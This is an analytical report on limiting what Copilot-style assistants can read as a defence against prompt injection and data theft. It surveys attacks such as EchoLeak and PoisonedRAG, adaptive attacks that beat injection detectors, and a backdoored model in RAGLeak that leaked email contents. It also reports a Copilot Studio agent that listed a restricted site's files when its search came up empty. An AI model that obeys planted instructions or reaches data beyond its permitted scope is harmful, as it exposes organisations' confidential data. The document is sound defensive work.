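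| CoSnitch (2026) | Link that the user clicks, or web page that the user asks Copilot to summarise | No | Yes, if the user had connected fewer apps |
| Copilot Cowork demonstration (2026) | Skill file that the user uploads | No | Probably, for data that Cowork could not reach |
| ConfusedPilot (2024) | Document inside the organisation | No | Yes for secrets on hidden sites, and hiding the site with the planted document could also keep the instruction out |

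VentureBeat is therefore wrong to claim that blocking external email and restricting Markdown removes the attack surface "entirely". The claim was already too strong in February 2026, because the ConfusedPilot attack had used internal documents two years earlier.

### Why blocking most routes may not remove most of the risk

In four of the six attacks, the instruction came by a route other than outside email. These counts can't show what share of all attacks blocking outside email would prevent, because the table includes attacks for their different routes, and security researchers look for routes that nobody has reported yet. Criminals may prefer whichever route is easiest, which could well be email.

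A count of routes is also misleading because attackers can choose which one to use. Suppose an organisation's assistant can receive a planted instruction in ten ways, and the organisation blocks nine. Nine attempts in ten would fail if attackers picked a route at random and never changed it, but an attacker who learns that nine routes are closed will use the tenth.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose an instruction in an outside email leads to a theft 30 per cent of the time, one in a message that a colleague forwards does so 20 per cent of the time, and each of the other eight routes succeeds 5 per cent of the time. If p₁ to p₁₀ are these chances, an attacker who knows them faces a chance of success equal to

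max(p₁, p₂, …, p₁₀) = 30 per cent.

Blocking outside email lowers the maximum to 20 per cent. Blocking the eight weakest routes as well leaves it at 20 per cent, because the attacker can still use forwarded messages, the best route that remains. The organisation has now closed nine of its ten routes and cut its risk by a third. If it had closed forwarded messages and left one of the weak routes open, it would still have closed nine routes, but the risk would have fallen to 5 per cent, a cut of five sixths.

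However, not every attacker adapts. Suppose that, of 100 attackers, 80 send the same email to thousands of companies and move on if it fails, while 20 study their target. With every route open, all of them use email and 30 succeed. After the organisation closes every route except forwarded messages, none of the 80 succeed and 4 of the other 20 do. The number of successful attackers falls by 87 per cent, close to the nine tenths expected from counting routes. If all 100 adapted and succeeded at the same rate as those 20, 20 would still succeed.

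The value of blocking outside email depends on who is attacking. EchoLeak and ReLeak were dangerous partly because they required only one message and no action by the victim. If Copilot ignores outside email, the attacker has to get a colleague to forward the message, persuade someone to click a link or upload a file, or break into an internal account. Each of these takes more effort and gives a person or another security product a chance to notice. An attacker who wants one particular contract may think the effort worthwhile, but someone sending mass email probably won't.

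The same reasoning applies to the routes by which data can leave. ReLeak's three routes worked independently, so an organisation that had closed two would still have been open to the third. The reasoning also applies to classifiers, because an attacker can look for the wording that a classifier handles worst.

### How much narrower retrieval can save

Defenders can limit what an assistant retrieves without guessing the attacker's route. If the supplier contract is on a site that Copilot's search skips, the search should skip it whether the request came from the employee, an outside email, a malicious link or an instruction in Copilot's memory. Reddy and Gujral make the same point in terms of least privilege, arguing that an assistant can leak only what it can access.

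VentureBeat's case for RCD as a defence against injection is sound for a file that the model really cannot reach. The model can send the search any query the attacker wants, but it does not run the code that reads the flag.

The qualification "really is out of reach" matters more under attack than in ordinary use. The agent in Kusenberg and Karafilov's test got around RCD although nobody had asked it to look for another way. An attacker could use an injected instruction to tell the agent to try every tool it has, so a gap that ordinary users rarely meet could become a common way to steal data. A contract that is already open in Word is exposed too.

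Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, doubts that this kind of restriction can keep up with agents. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, he compares it to "a game of Whac-a-Mole", because agents work on users' computers with users' access and find data that nobody explicitly gave them. He would assume that agents will find sensitive data, and would focus on detecting when they do and reacting quickly.

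Bargury is right that a list of hidden sites will miss things, but in the attacks described here, detection can come too late. In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser loaded the image and could not be recovered afterwards. Monitoring might prevent the next theft or reveal an instruction still in an assistant's memory, but it can't replace keeping the most valuable files away from the assistant. Bargury's objection is stronger for agents that can use a whole computer than for a chat assistant with one search tool, because those agents have many more ways to reach a file.

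Narrowing retrieval has a similar problem to the one with routes, because attackers choose what to take. In EchoLeak, the attacker used an email to request the most sensitive information in the assistant's context. If an organisation hides 900 of the 1,000 files that an assistant can find, an attacker can still take the most valuable of the remaining 100, so the loss may fall by less than nine tenths. It may barely fall at all if those 100 include a spreadsheet with every supplier's prices.

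An organisation should therefore choose what to hide by how much damage its theft would do, which may mean hiding a few sites carefully and leaving thousands alone. It also needs to protect data outside SharePoint, because SearchLeak could take emails and meeting details, which RCD doesn't cover. Hiding a contract may not help if an attacker can find the company's price limit in a draft.

The two kinds of restriction complement each other. Suppose, with the figures above, that blocking outside email lowers an adaptive attacker's chance of success from 30 to 20 per cent, and that hiding the most valuable sites lowers the damage from a successful theft from £100,000 to £40,000. The expected loss per attacker falls from £30,000 to £20,000 with the email restriction alone, to £12,000 with the retrieval restriction alone, and to £8,000 with both. These figures are invented, and with different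 ones the email restriction could reduce the loss more than the retrieval restriction. But only the email restriction loses some of its effect when the attacker changes route.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a design rule published in October 2025, turns a version of the trifecta into a limit. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through some other reliable check.

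The last property in Meta's rule is broader than Willison's. His trifecta describes data theft, so its last property covers only sending data out. Meta's also covers changes, such as deleting files or placing an order. An assistant that followed the impostor's email and ordered unwanted chairs would have made a change on a stranger's instruction without leaking any data.

The rule allows three arrangements for the purchasing question. The assistant may read the supplier's emails and the contract if it can't send anything out or make changes. It may read the emails and send replies if it can't access the contract or other private data. Or it may use the contract and send messages if it doesn't read anything untrustworthy. The restrictions on external content and retrieval scope are ways to achieve the last two.

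Copilot was designed to be close to the first arrangement, with safeguards on links, images and the network access of its code tool. ReLeak shows how hard that is to achieve. A customer who assessed Copilot from Microsoft's documentation might have counted two properties and missed the third, which background software and the code tool supplied. Applying the rule correctly depends on knowing everything an agent can do.

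The rule also treats each property as present or absent, whereas the restrictions in Microsoft's products are partial. With outside email excluded, Copilot can still read untrusted text in forwarded messages, guest files and internal documents that a contractor can edit. Hiding ten SharePoint sites still leaves it with access to private data in the mailbox. Under a strict reading of the rule, neither setting reduces the number of properties that count as present, so an assistant with both settings on could still need a person's approval for anything it sends or changes.

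Separate sessions can reduce the count while taking less away from the user. The employee could use one session to read the supplier's emails, with no access to internal files, and another to ask questions about the contract, with no access to the emails. This works only if no text passes between the sessions. If the assistant keeps a memory across conversations, an instruction from the first session can turn up in the second, as happened in later chats with CoSnitch's malicious web page. Pasting the first session's summary into the second would have the same effect.

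Human approval has a similar weak point. It works when the software recognises that an action, such as sending an email, needs approval and can show the employee what will happen. EchoLeak sent data out through an image that the browser loaded automatically. In one of ReLeak's attacks, Microsoft's background software contacted the attacker's server, possibly after the employee had closed the chat. Copilot did not ask the employee to approve anything in either case.

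## How much protection have controlled experiments measured?

Researchers have measured some of the effects of limiting what a model can read by running the same attack with and without the limit. The most detailed experiments date from 2024 and used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so their exact percentages are out of date. Results that depend on how a system is built rather than on how capable its model is should stay valid for longer.

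### Passing on only the data a task needs

In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) studied an assistant that talks to outsiders on a user's behalf, for example to book a restaurant table. The assistant has a user profile with up to 26 fields, including name, phone number, medications and religious beliefs. The restaurant needs a few of these, and a hostile restaurant tries to get the others.

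In the attack, called context hijacking, the outsider invents a situation that would make disclosure seem reasonable. In one example, aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the assistant reveals the user's age. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to write many such stories.

The experiments compared AirGapAgent with an ordinary design, in which a single model received the user's whole profile and an instruction to share only what the task required. AirGapAgent used two models. Before the conversation with an outsider began, the first model read the user's task and profile and selected the fields that the task needed. It never saw the outsider's messages. The second model held the conversation and received only the selected fields.

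The privacy score is the share of private items that the assistant kept from the outsider. The usefulness score is the share of appropriate questions that it answered correctly.

| Model | Privacy under attack, whole profile | Privacy under attack, selected fields | Usefulness without attack, whole profile | Usefulness without attack, selected fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
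| Gemini Pro | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

Without an attack, the instruction alone worked well. Gemini Ultra protected 94.4 per cent of private items when given the whole profile and 97.2 per cent when given only selected fields. Testing only ordinary conversations would therefore have shown little benefit from the restriction, although it more than doubled the privacy score under attack.

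The loss in usefulness ranged from less than one percentage point for GPT-4 to about ten for Gemini Ultra, because the model selecting the data sometimes left out a field that the outsider legitimately needed. Bagdasarian and colleagues suggest letting the assistant ask the user to approve any further disclosure. That would recover some usefulness, but the user could still believe a false story and approve.

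Unlike RCD, AirGapAgent sets a new limit for each task, which is closer to least privilege. But it relies on a language model to decide what to include, and the model makes mistakes.

### How the selection can go wrong

With Gemini Ultra, the first model always left out medications when the task didn't call for them. But it passed on the user's name in 37 per cent of the cases where the name was private, and the user's age in half of them.

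Its accuracy also depended on a clear task. The researchers replaced task descriptions, such as booking a table for dinner, with a general subject, such as "recommendations" or "healthcare". Even without an attack, the average privacy score fell from 96.8 to 68.6 per cent. For film recommendations, it fell from 95.7 to 50 per cent. Office questions are often vague too. An employee who asks "What did we agree with the supplier?" might need the contract price or only the delivery date.

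The results above come from multiple-choice questions. When the assistant could answer freely, Gemini Ultra's privacy score under attack on the full set of fields and tasks was 84.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent for multiple choice. Part of this difference probably comes from the scoring, which checked for a set refusal phrase and so could count a guess or a differently worded refusal as a leak. The free-answer score for pet ownership was only 30 per cent, even though the first model withheld that field every time it was private.

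The experiment used 20 invented profiles, and each conversation had one question and one answer. Gemini Ultra also labelled which disclosures were appropriate, which gave it an advantage when it was the model doing the selecting.

A bigger difference from office work is that AirGapAgent treats the user's own data as trustworthy. That is reasonable for a list of profile fields, but a mailbox contains emails from strangers. If the first model searched the purchasing employee's mailbox, it would read the impostor's email, which could contain an instruction to select the contract. An office version would need to keep outside text away from the first model as well.

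### Newer work on giving agents less data

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) measured how little private information a user's prompt can reveal while still getting a good answer. More capable models needed less of this information, but even the best models tested had difficulty predicting how much could be removed.

*Minim* (2026) describes a filter that runs on the user's side and gives an agent a reduced view of the available content. The filter kept 12 per cent of the content, while general-purpose models given the same job kept about 26 to 35 per cent, and the larger ones tended to keep more of the sensitive material. Minim's filter still kept 99.3 per cent of the items that the agent needed to act, a better result than five of the seven models in the comparison. It kept 94.9 per cent of the useful background, slightly less than the 95.1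 to 96.6 per cent that the general-purpose models kept.

These results suggest that better models make it easier to work with less data, but that being better isn't enough reason to let them choose the data. A purpose-built filter may lose less of the useful material than AirGapAgent's first model did in 2024, although the two experiments used different tasks and scores.

A filter also has to control everything the agent can reach. *GapLeak* (2026) studied web agents that lacked some of the information they needed for a task. The agents searched for it in sensitive sources they could open but were not authorised to use. Manipulated guidance on a website then led them to disclose what they had collected. Instructions to follow least privilege only partly reduced the disclosure and made the agents less successful at their tasks.

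*GapLeak* criticises AirGapAgent for limiting what an agent is authorised to use but not what it can reach. The criticism is fair for an agent with a browser or file tools, but it applies less to the 2024 experiment, because the second model had no tool for fetching the rest of the profile. The Copilot Studio agent behaved much like the agents in *GapLeak* when its searches found nothing and it listed a site's files instead. Removing data from the context may prompt an agent to look for it elsewhere.

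### Limiting how much a search returns

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much private text an attacker could extract from a retrieval system by asking it questions. They used two collections: about 500,000 emails by employees of the American company Enron, and about 200,000 medical conversations between patients and doctors.

Each attack prompt had two parts. The first influenced what the search found, and the second was an instruction to repeat the model's context. In untargeted attacks, the first part was random web text. In targeted attacks, it was a phrase such as "My phone number is" or a request for information about a disease. The attacker here was the system's user, but an outsider could plant a similar instruction in an email that an assistant reads.

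In a test using GPT-3.5 and the Enron emails, 250 untargeted prompts retrieved 452 different emails. For 116 of the prompts, the model copied at least 20 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the retrieved text.

*LeakDojo* (2026) separates the two steps in such an attack. Its coverage score measures how widely the attacker's queries reach into the collection. If N queries each retrieve k passages,

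coverage = number of different passages retrieved ÷ (k × N).

Zeng and colleagues retrieved two emails per prompt, so coverage in the Enron attack was 452 ÷ (2 × 250), or about 0.90. LeakDojo's other score is the share of queries whose answers reproduce much of a retrieved passage. A similar measure for the Enron attack is 121 ÷ 250, or about 0.48. Narrower retrieval should lower coverage, while teaching a model to refuse should lower the share of queries whose answers reproduce passages.

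Retrieving fewer emails per prompt, the simplest of several defences Zeng and colleagues tried, did not reliably reduce the leakage. In the targeted attack on GPT-3.5, the attacker extracted 200 personal details when the search returned one email, 224 with two and 147 with four. A well-worded query returns the most relevant email first, so the attacker can still get that email when the limit is one.

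The untargeted attack produced 240 answers closely resembling stored emails when each prompt included four emails, and 121 when it included one. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble repeating long contexts in full. Current models handle long contexts better, so returning many passages may be riskier now than it was in their tests.

They also tested a distance threshold, which limits a search by meaning to passages within a set distance of the question. Without one, the search returns the closest passages even if none is very close. The table shows the results for the medical conversations, using the small model Llama-2-7B-Chat. Answer quality is scored from 0 to 1 by how closely the wording matched a real doctor's reply.

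| Maximum distance | Passages copied in the untargeted attack | Medical conversations extracted in the targeted attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 121 | 122 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 63 | 127 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 112 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 73 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

A limit of 0.6 stopped nearly all the untargeted leakage and reduced answer quality only slightly. It barely affected the targeted attack, because the attacker asked about diseases much as a patient would, and the limit filters passages by relevance without checking whether the person asking should have them. Stopping the targeted attack took a limit of 0.2, which reduced answer quality by about 30 per cent. Even at that limit, an attacker who knew roughly what a particular patient had written could probably have written prompts closer to the patient's text than the ones tested.

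Another defence used a model to cut each retrieved passage down to the parts relevant to the question. In the untargeted medical attack, this reduced the number of copied passages from 117 to 64, or to 51 when the model could also reword the text. In the targeted medical attack, the number of extracted conversations fell from 89 to about 42.

Summarising did not protect personal details in the Enron emails. Zeng and colleagues write that it increased this leakage, but their detailed results show 12 leaked items without summarising and 11 or 12 with it. The attacker had asked about the phone number, so a summary of the relevant parts would keep it.

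Summarising also lowered the medical answer score from 0.39 to 0.13. The score without retrieval was 0.10, so summarising removed about nine tenths of the benefit of retrieval. The score is based on matching words, which may exaggerate the loss, and a stronger model might write better summaries. Even so, a company would be unlikely to accept answers this much worse in order to halve its leakage.

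Filtering within a document can remove material that a rule about whole documents leaves in. In an example from *RAGLeak* (2026), a user asked only for the dates of a golf tournament. The retrieved email contained the dates and also several email addresses, a postal address and telephone numbers. A model with a hidden backdoor put a disguised copy of the email in its answer, and the attacker recovered most of the text. Microsoft's external-email condition admits or excludes whole emails, and RCD does the same with files, so neither removes the telephone numbers from an item that the assistant may use.

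### Testing access checks during retrieval

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protection for retrieval systems, cites two newer measurements of access control. One of these, a 2026 study by Namboothiri, found that systems which search first and check permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 per cent of its basic queries. This suggests that such systems routinely fetch forbidden text, though users may see it less often because a later filter could still remove it.

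The other study, by Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), put the check inside the database, so that a query could return only records belonging to the right organisation. Leakage between organisations fell from two in 1,000 queries (0.2 per cent) to none. This difference is small, and a test of that size would find no leaks about 14 per cent of the time even if the true rate had stayed at 0.2 per cent. The better reason to trust the design is that the database never returns another organisation's records, provided that it applies the rule and the records carry the correct owner.

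*Protection Is Not One Event* also warns that a score of zero unauthorised retrievals does not measure misuse of authorised text. The contract negotiator's assistant could get this score and still leak her contract.

### How few planted texts are enough

The opposite experiment adds hostile text to a collection to see how much is needed to change an answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose questions with short factual answers, picked a false answer for each, and wrote texts designed to make a retrieval system give that false answer.

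In the harder version, the attacker could not see the collection or test the search system or the model. Each planted text began with the expected question, which made the search likely to find it, and continued with an invented passage supporting the false answer. For the question of who runs OpenAI, for example, the passage stated that Tim Cook had left Apple to become OpenAI's chief executive.

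Zou and colleagues added five such texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts, and the system retrieved five texts for each answer. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 each gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the 100 chosen questions. With two larger collections, the attack succeeded against PaLM 2 on 99 and 91 per cent of questions. Without the attack, the system answered 70 to 83 per cent of the questions correctly.

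Five planted texts in a collection of 2.68 million is about one in 536,000. The collection's size gave little protection because the model read only the five texts closest to the question, and nearly all of those were planted. An organisation therefore can't judge an exclusion rule by the percentage of outside text it removes. A rule could block almost every outside email and still fail for the supplier question if the few that remained were all about the supplier.

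Retrieving more text weakened the attack but did not stop it. On one collection, the attack succeeded 41 per cent of the time when the system retrieved 50 texts, about a tenth of them planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports an attack that used only one planted text per question and outperformed earlier attacks. In an office, a single forwarded email or quoted reply could supply that text.

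In PoisonedRAG, invented passages worked better than direct instructions to give the false answer. The passages succeeded on 97, 99 and 91 per cent of questions in the three collections, compared with 62, 93 and 71 per cent for the instructions. Injection detectors may miss such passages, since a false statement about a supplier's discount need not contain a command. Excluding the sender would keep out both the passages and the instructions.

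Other defences did little to stop the attack. Rephrasing the question before searching lowered the attack's success rate in the first collection from 97 to 87 per cent. Removing duplicate texts had no effect because each planted text was different. An agent that searched in several steps was harder to mislead, but the attack still succeeded 52 to 72 per cent of the time.

Zou and colleagues measured false answers, not stolen data, and their attacker knew the questions in advance. They didn't test a rule for excluding outsiders' text, so their results show how much damage a few texts can do once they get past such a rule, but not how often that would happen.

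### Detectors against attackers who adapt

Many developers test an injection defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead let attackers adjust to each of 12 defences. In one method, a language model proposed variations of an attack, software scored them, and the next round started from the best ones. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences.

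| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text and tells the model how to treat it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90% |
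| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |

Fixed attacks had made some of these defences look excellent, succeeding as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign. On a selected group of tests, human attackers collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69 per cent of the time for the automated search.

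Nasr and colleagues did not test Copilot, where Microsoft combines Spotlighting with other safeguards. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. Someone emailing a company would normally know less. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

None of the 12 defences limits what a model may read, so the study doesn't show how well restrictions would hold up against the same kind of attack. AirGapAgent's 96.7 per cent privacy score isn't directly comparable with these failures, because the stories used against AirGapAgent were not tuned to defeat its selection step.

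AirGapAgent's results allow a rougher comparison. On the full set of fields and tasks, its first model left out about 90 per cent of the private items. Even if an attacker's story made the second model reveal everything it had, the model could not reveal those items except by guessing, for example by working out a name from an email address. Rewording an attack, which can defeat a detector completely, can't extract data that the model never received. To get around the restriction, an attacker would have to corrupt the selection or find another route to the data, and the AirGapAgent experiment did not measure how often that would work.

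### Letting outside text in but controlling its effects

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets an assistant read untrusted text but limits what that text can cause. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern. One model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and another handles the untrusted text. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the system labels data by its source and checks a policy before each use of a tool.

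Suppose the purchasing employee asks the assistant to compare the supplier's offer with the contract and email the result to finance. A planted instruction might make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of the finance department's. Because the address came from an outside email, a policy could stop the assistant from sending contract data there. The employee would still get her comparison, which would be impossible if the system kept outside email and internal files entirely apart.

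*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and tool filtering (limiting the tools an agent can use), with a modest loss of usefulness. These results came from AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and injection attacks. Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among their 12 defences. CaMeL's policy checks run in ordinary code, but someone has to write policies that cover every harmful action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also warns that some features of Python make it hard to guarantee where information can flow.

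### From prototypes to Copilot

None of these experiments tested RCD or Microsoft's external-email condition. Kusenberg and Karafilov tried RCD, and Office 365 for IT Pros tried the email condition, but both trials were small checks of ordinary use, without an attacker.

The laboratory results can't be used as a success rate for Copilot, because its search, tools and safeguards differ from those of the research systems. The experiments also tested only restrictions that were working. In AirGapAgent, the second model didn't receive the omitted fields. Nobody introduced a fault like CW1226324 to see whether the software would start passing them on, so the results are of little use for estimating how often bugs cause a restriction to fail.

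There is also little evidence on how restrictions work together. *SoK* found no research on how defences against leaks from a retrieval collection affect one another, such as whether removing names from documents makes access controls more effective. The experiments on private data and those on planted texts used different systems and measures of success, so their percentages can't be multiplied to estimate how much protection an organisation would get from both blocking outside email and hiding its contracts.

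## What do the restrictions cost, and how can an organisation check that they work?

Copilot's answers leave out text it cannot read. Microsoft warns that overusing RCD can make results inaccurate as well as incomplete. An answer can be inaccurate when the current version of a document is hidden but an older one is not. If the 2026 price list is on a restricted site and the 2024 list is still on an open one, Copilot may quote the 2024 prices as if they still applied.

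RCD also affects people who never open Copilot's chat window. A restricted site's files also disappear from their own searches, and they can no longer create pages with AI on that site. Microsoft suggests telling helpdesk teams what to expect.

### A sales team whose assistant cannot read customers' emails

Suppose an administrator turns on the external-email condition for a sales team whose customers include a hotel chain. The results below are inferences from how the condition works.

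| Request to Copilot | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Summarise the email that the hotel chain sent this morning | Fails, because Copilot cannot use the email |
| Draft a reply to the chain's complaint | Fails, or produces a general apology that ignores the details |
| When does the chain want delivery? | Gives a date from an internal note, which the chain may have changed since |
| Which customers complained this month? | Lists only the complaints that colleagues mentioned internally |

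When Copilot can't summarise the email, the salesperson notices and opens her inbox. But she has less reason to check the delivery date or the list of complaints, because both look like complete answers.

Copilot can still read whatever she quoted from the chain's emails in her replies. But it usually can't find out anything about the customer more recent than her last reply, and she is often asking about the messages she hasn't answered yet. Copilot shows a notice that a policy excluded some content, but a salesperson gets outside email all day and may see the notice so often that she stops reading it.

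Experiments on other retrieval systems suggest that partial material is more likely to mislead than irrelevant material. *I Don't Know* (2026) put 30 questions to a system based on a GPT model. The system answered 22 confidently when it had relevant context and 19 when the context was incomplete. With irrelevant context, the GPT-based versions expressed uncertainty in 114 of 120 runs. These figures count confident answers, not errors, since a confident answer can still be right. Adding steps in which the system assessed its own uncertainty cut confident answers from 19 to 6 when the context was incomplete, but one of these steps also cut them from 22 to 12 when the context was relevant.

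Telling Copilot to admit when information is missing may help with some of the sales team's requests. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a study by Setiawan in which telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. Such an instruction might stop Copilot from inventing a summary of this morning's email. It would help less with the delivery date, because an outdated internal note looks like good evidence. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that most models held back from answering when a retrieved passage was incomplete, but often made up answers to ambiguous questions that general knowledge seemed to cover. Copilot could therefore answer a question about the hotel chain's payment terms with the terms that are usual in the trade.

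### What the surveys count

The available surveys measure exposed data and delayed projects, but not whether restrictions make an assistant's answers worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* reports that two thirds of organisations in a July 2026 survey had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, ran the survey of 279 decision-makers.

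ShareGate, another company that sells such software, surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders. *ShareGate survey says AI exposed data at 29% of firms* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 93 per cent were confident that their governance could support AI, while 29 per cent said AI had already exposed data. At least 22 per cent must therefore have been confident despite reporting an exposure. HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data* reports that another 8 per cent did not know whether AI had exposed data.

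The security company Concentric AI reported that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025, according to TechRadar. That number presumably includes employees' authorised use of documents, so it is a poor guide to how many records an organisation should hide.

These companies profit from concern about oversharing, and their surveys rely on what respondents chose to report. Still, the CoreView result suggests that if an organisation would otherwise postpone Copilot, it is fairer to compare a restricted assistant with no assistant than with an unrestricted one. The sales team may still benefit from an assistant that reads only internal material.

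### How employees get around the restrictions

A salesperson who wants the hotel chain's email summarised can copy its text into the chat. The external-email condition doesn't catch this because it checks the sender's domain, and pasted text has no sender. She can also upload the email as a file. According to Microsoft, DLP doesn't scan uploaded files.

If the email contains a planted instruction, she pastes that in too. The instruction then arrives as part of her own request, so defences that distrust only retrieved text may miss it, as they could in the SearchLeak attack. Pasting is still safer than letting Copilot read the whole inbox, because a person has to choose the message. EchoLeak worked because Copilot selected the attacker's email without anyone asking for it. An organisation could reduce the remaining risk by giving sales staff a separate chat tool for outside text, with no access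 to internal files.

Employees may also switch to a different assistant. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* reports tests from May 2026 in which Copilot and three competing assistants tried to summarise a SharePoint file. The competing assistants reached it through connectors, which let an outside service fetch files with the user's permissions.

| Condition | Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
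|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLP rule covers the labelled file | Blocked | Read the file | Read the file | Read the file |
| RCD is on, and the user has used the file recently | Found it | Found it after several prompts | Found it | Found it |
| RCD is on, and the user has not used the file recently | Did not find it | Did not find it | Did not find it | Did not find it |
| Restricted Access Control excludes the user | No access | No access | No access | Gave a brief summary from search metadata |

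Microsoft published the comparison to persuade customers to choose Copilot over these products, but the RCD results do not favour Copilot. They are also relevant to VentureBeat's claim, because the three competitors did not apply the DLP rule at all and in this respect resemble a Copilot whose DLP check has failed. RCD still hid the file from them when the user had not opened it recently, probably because the connectors depend on Microsoft's search, which reads the RCD flag. A connector that listed a folder instead of searching might get a different result, as the Copilot Studio agent did.

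Some connectors copy files to the other company's systems in advance. According to Microsoft, such a copy reflects SharePoint's permissions at the last synchronisation, so a site that an administrator closes today may stay readable elsewhere for a while. If an organisation restricts Copilot but leaves these connectors on, employees may take their questions to a tool with fewer restrictions.

### Choosing sites, and deciding when to lift the restriction

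Microsoft recommends a selective list of sites for RCD, which administrators can compile from reports on who has access to what. These reports don't show whether the access is a mistake. For example, company-wide access is wrong for a folder of draft contracts but correct for the holiday policy. *Oversharing, Labels, and Data Protection*, a training page for Copilot administrators, therefore leaves that decision to the site's owner. If the owner doesn't reply, the site counts as unresolved, not approved.

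Finding and correcting excessive permissions takes a good deal of staff time. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* rates the effort as medium, and the work involves site owners, data stewards and security teams. According to the training page, Microsoft's software assesses the top 100 SharePoint sites each week. An organisation with 3,000 sites must examine the other 2,900 in another way or accept them as they are. Removing excessive access can also disrupt employees who rely on it. The work has to continue because people keep creating files, joining groups and sharing links.

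If RCD is only a stopgap until the owner of an overshared site corrects its permissions, the administrator can then lift it so that Copilot can use the site again. On the purchasing department's contract site, RCD guards against injected prompts, so it should stay on even when the permissions are correct. If nobody records that reason, a later administrator may see that the permissions are correct and remove the restriction.

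A stopgap can also last for years. *Restricted SharePoint Search Limits Copilot Results* (Berry, 2024) described the allow-list feature as a way to reduce leaks while companies updated their governance. It was due to reach customers in April 2024 and will end in January 2027. Organisations that used those 33 months to correct their permissions can do without the feature, but the rest will have the same overshared sites and little time to choose which to hide. In the ShareGate survey, only 51 per cent of respondents had completed an organisation-wide review after turning on AI tools.

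### Testing with planted facts

An organisation can test a restriction by asking Copilot for something the tester knows is there, as Redmond did with the invented Project Bunny. This is better than relying on the setting in an administrator's control panel, which doesn't prove that the restriction works. Redmond used a single message; a fuller test would use many planted facts and run regularly.

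**Planting the facts.** The tester writes short files and emails, each containing an invented detail that nobody could guess. One file might say that Project Bunny requires a deposit of £48,317, while a file in another location says that Project Heron requires £61,942. If £48,317 appears in an answer, the tester knows which file it came from. The question should ask for the deposit without mentioning the figure, and each question needs a new chat, because a model can repeat a number that is already in the conversation. The tester must also keep the list of planted facts outside Microsoft 365, or Copilot may find the list and quote from it.

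The detail belongs in the body of the file, not its title, because a title can appear even when a rule works as designed. In *Copilot and DLP policy behaviours*, an administrator posting as manojviduranga (2026) reported that Copilot seemed to show file names and snippets from files that a DLP rule should have protected. The post got no replies and doesn't establish a fault. A file name could be an ordinary citation, but a figure from the middle of the document would show that Copilot had used the text.

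**Adding an unrestricted control.** If Copilot doesn't produce the deposit, the restriction may have worked, or the search may have missed the file because it was new, badly worded or less relevant than ten others. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants that remember their owners' affairs, tested whether assistants withheld protected facts from people who should not receive them. With an ordinary keyword search, the protected item fell outside the top ten results for 56 of 73 questions (76.7 per cent). In those cases the assistant withheld the fact because the search had not retrieved it, rather than because the assistant had applied a permission.

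The tester therefore needs a similar file in an unrestricted place, and Copilot has to find that one. For a label rule, the training page recommends two files with the same text and permissions, only one of which has the label. If Copilot refuses both, the test is inconclusive. Testing the same file before and after the restriction is an even better control. The tester plants the file, confirms that Copilot can quote the deposit, turns on the restriction and asks again.

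Planting the file before applying the restriction has another advantage with RCD. SharePoint must reindex existing files before the restriction covers them, but it presumably flags new files when it first indexes them. A file created after the restriction could therefore be hidden from Copilot while thousands of older ones remain visible.

*Protection Is Not One Event* distinguishes between stopping a system from retrieving a document and stopping it from disclosing the contents, and a tester should record both. By the training page's standard, a test fails if the excluded document appears among the sources. That standard is right for RCD and outside email, which Copilot should not cite at all, but too strict for a label rule, which still allows citations.

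| What the tester sees | RCD or external-email condition | DLP label rule |
|---|---|---|
| The planted detail appears | Fail | Fail |
| Copilot cites the item without the detail | Fail | Pass, but the item's existence is visible |
| Neither appears, and Copilot finds the control | Pass | Pass |
| Neither appears, and Copilot misses the control | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

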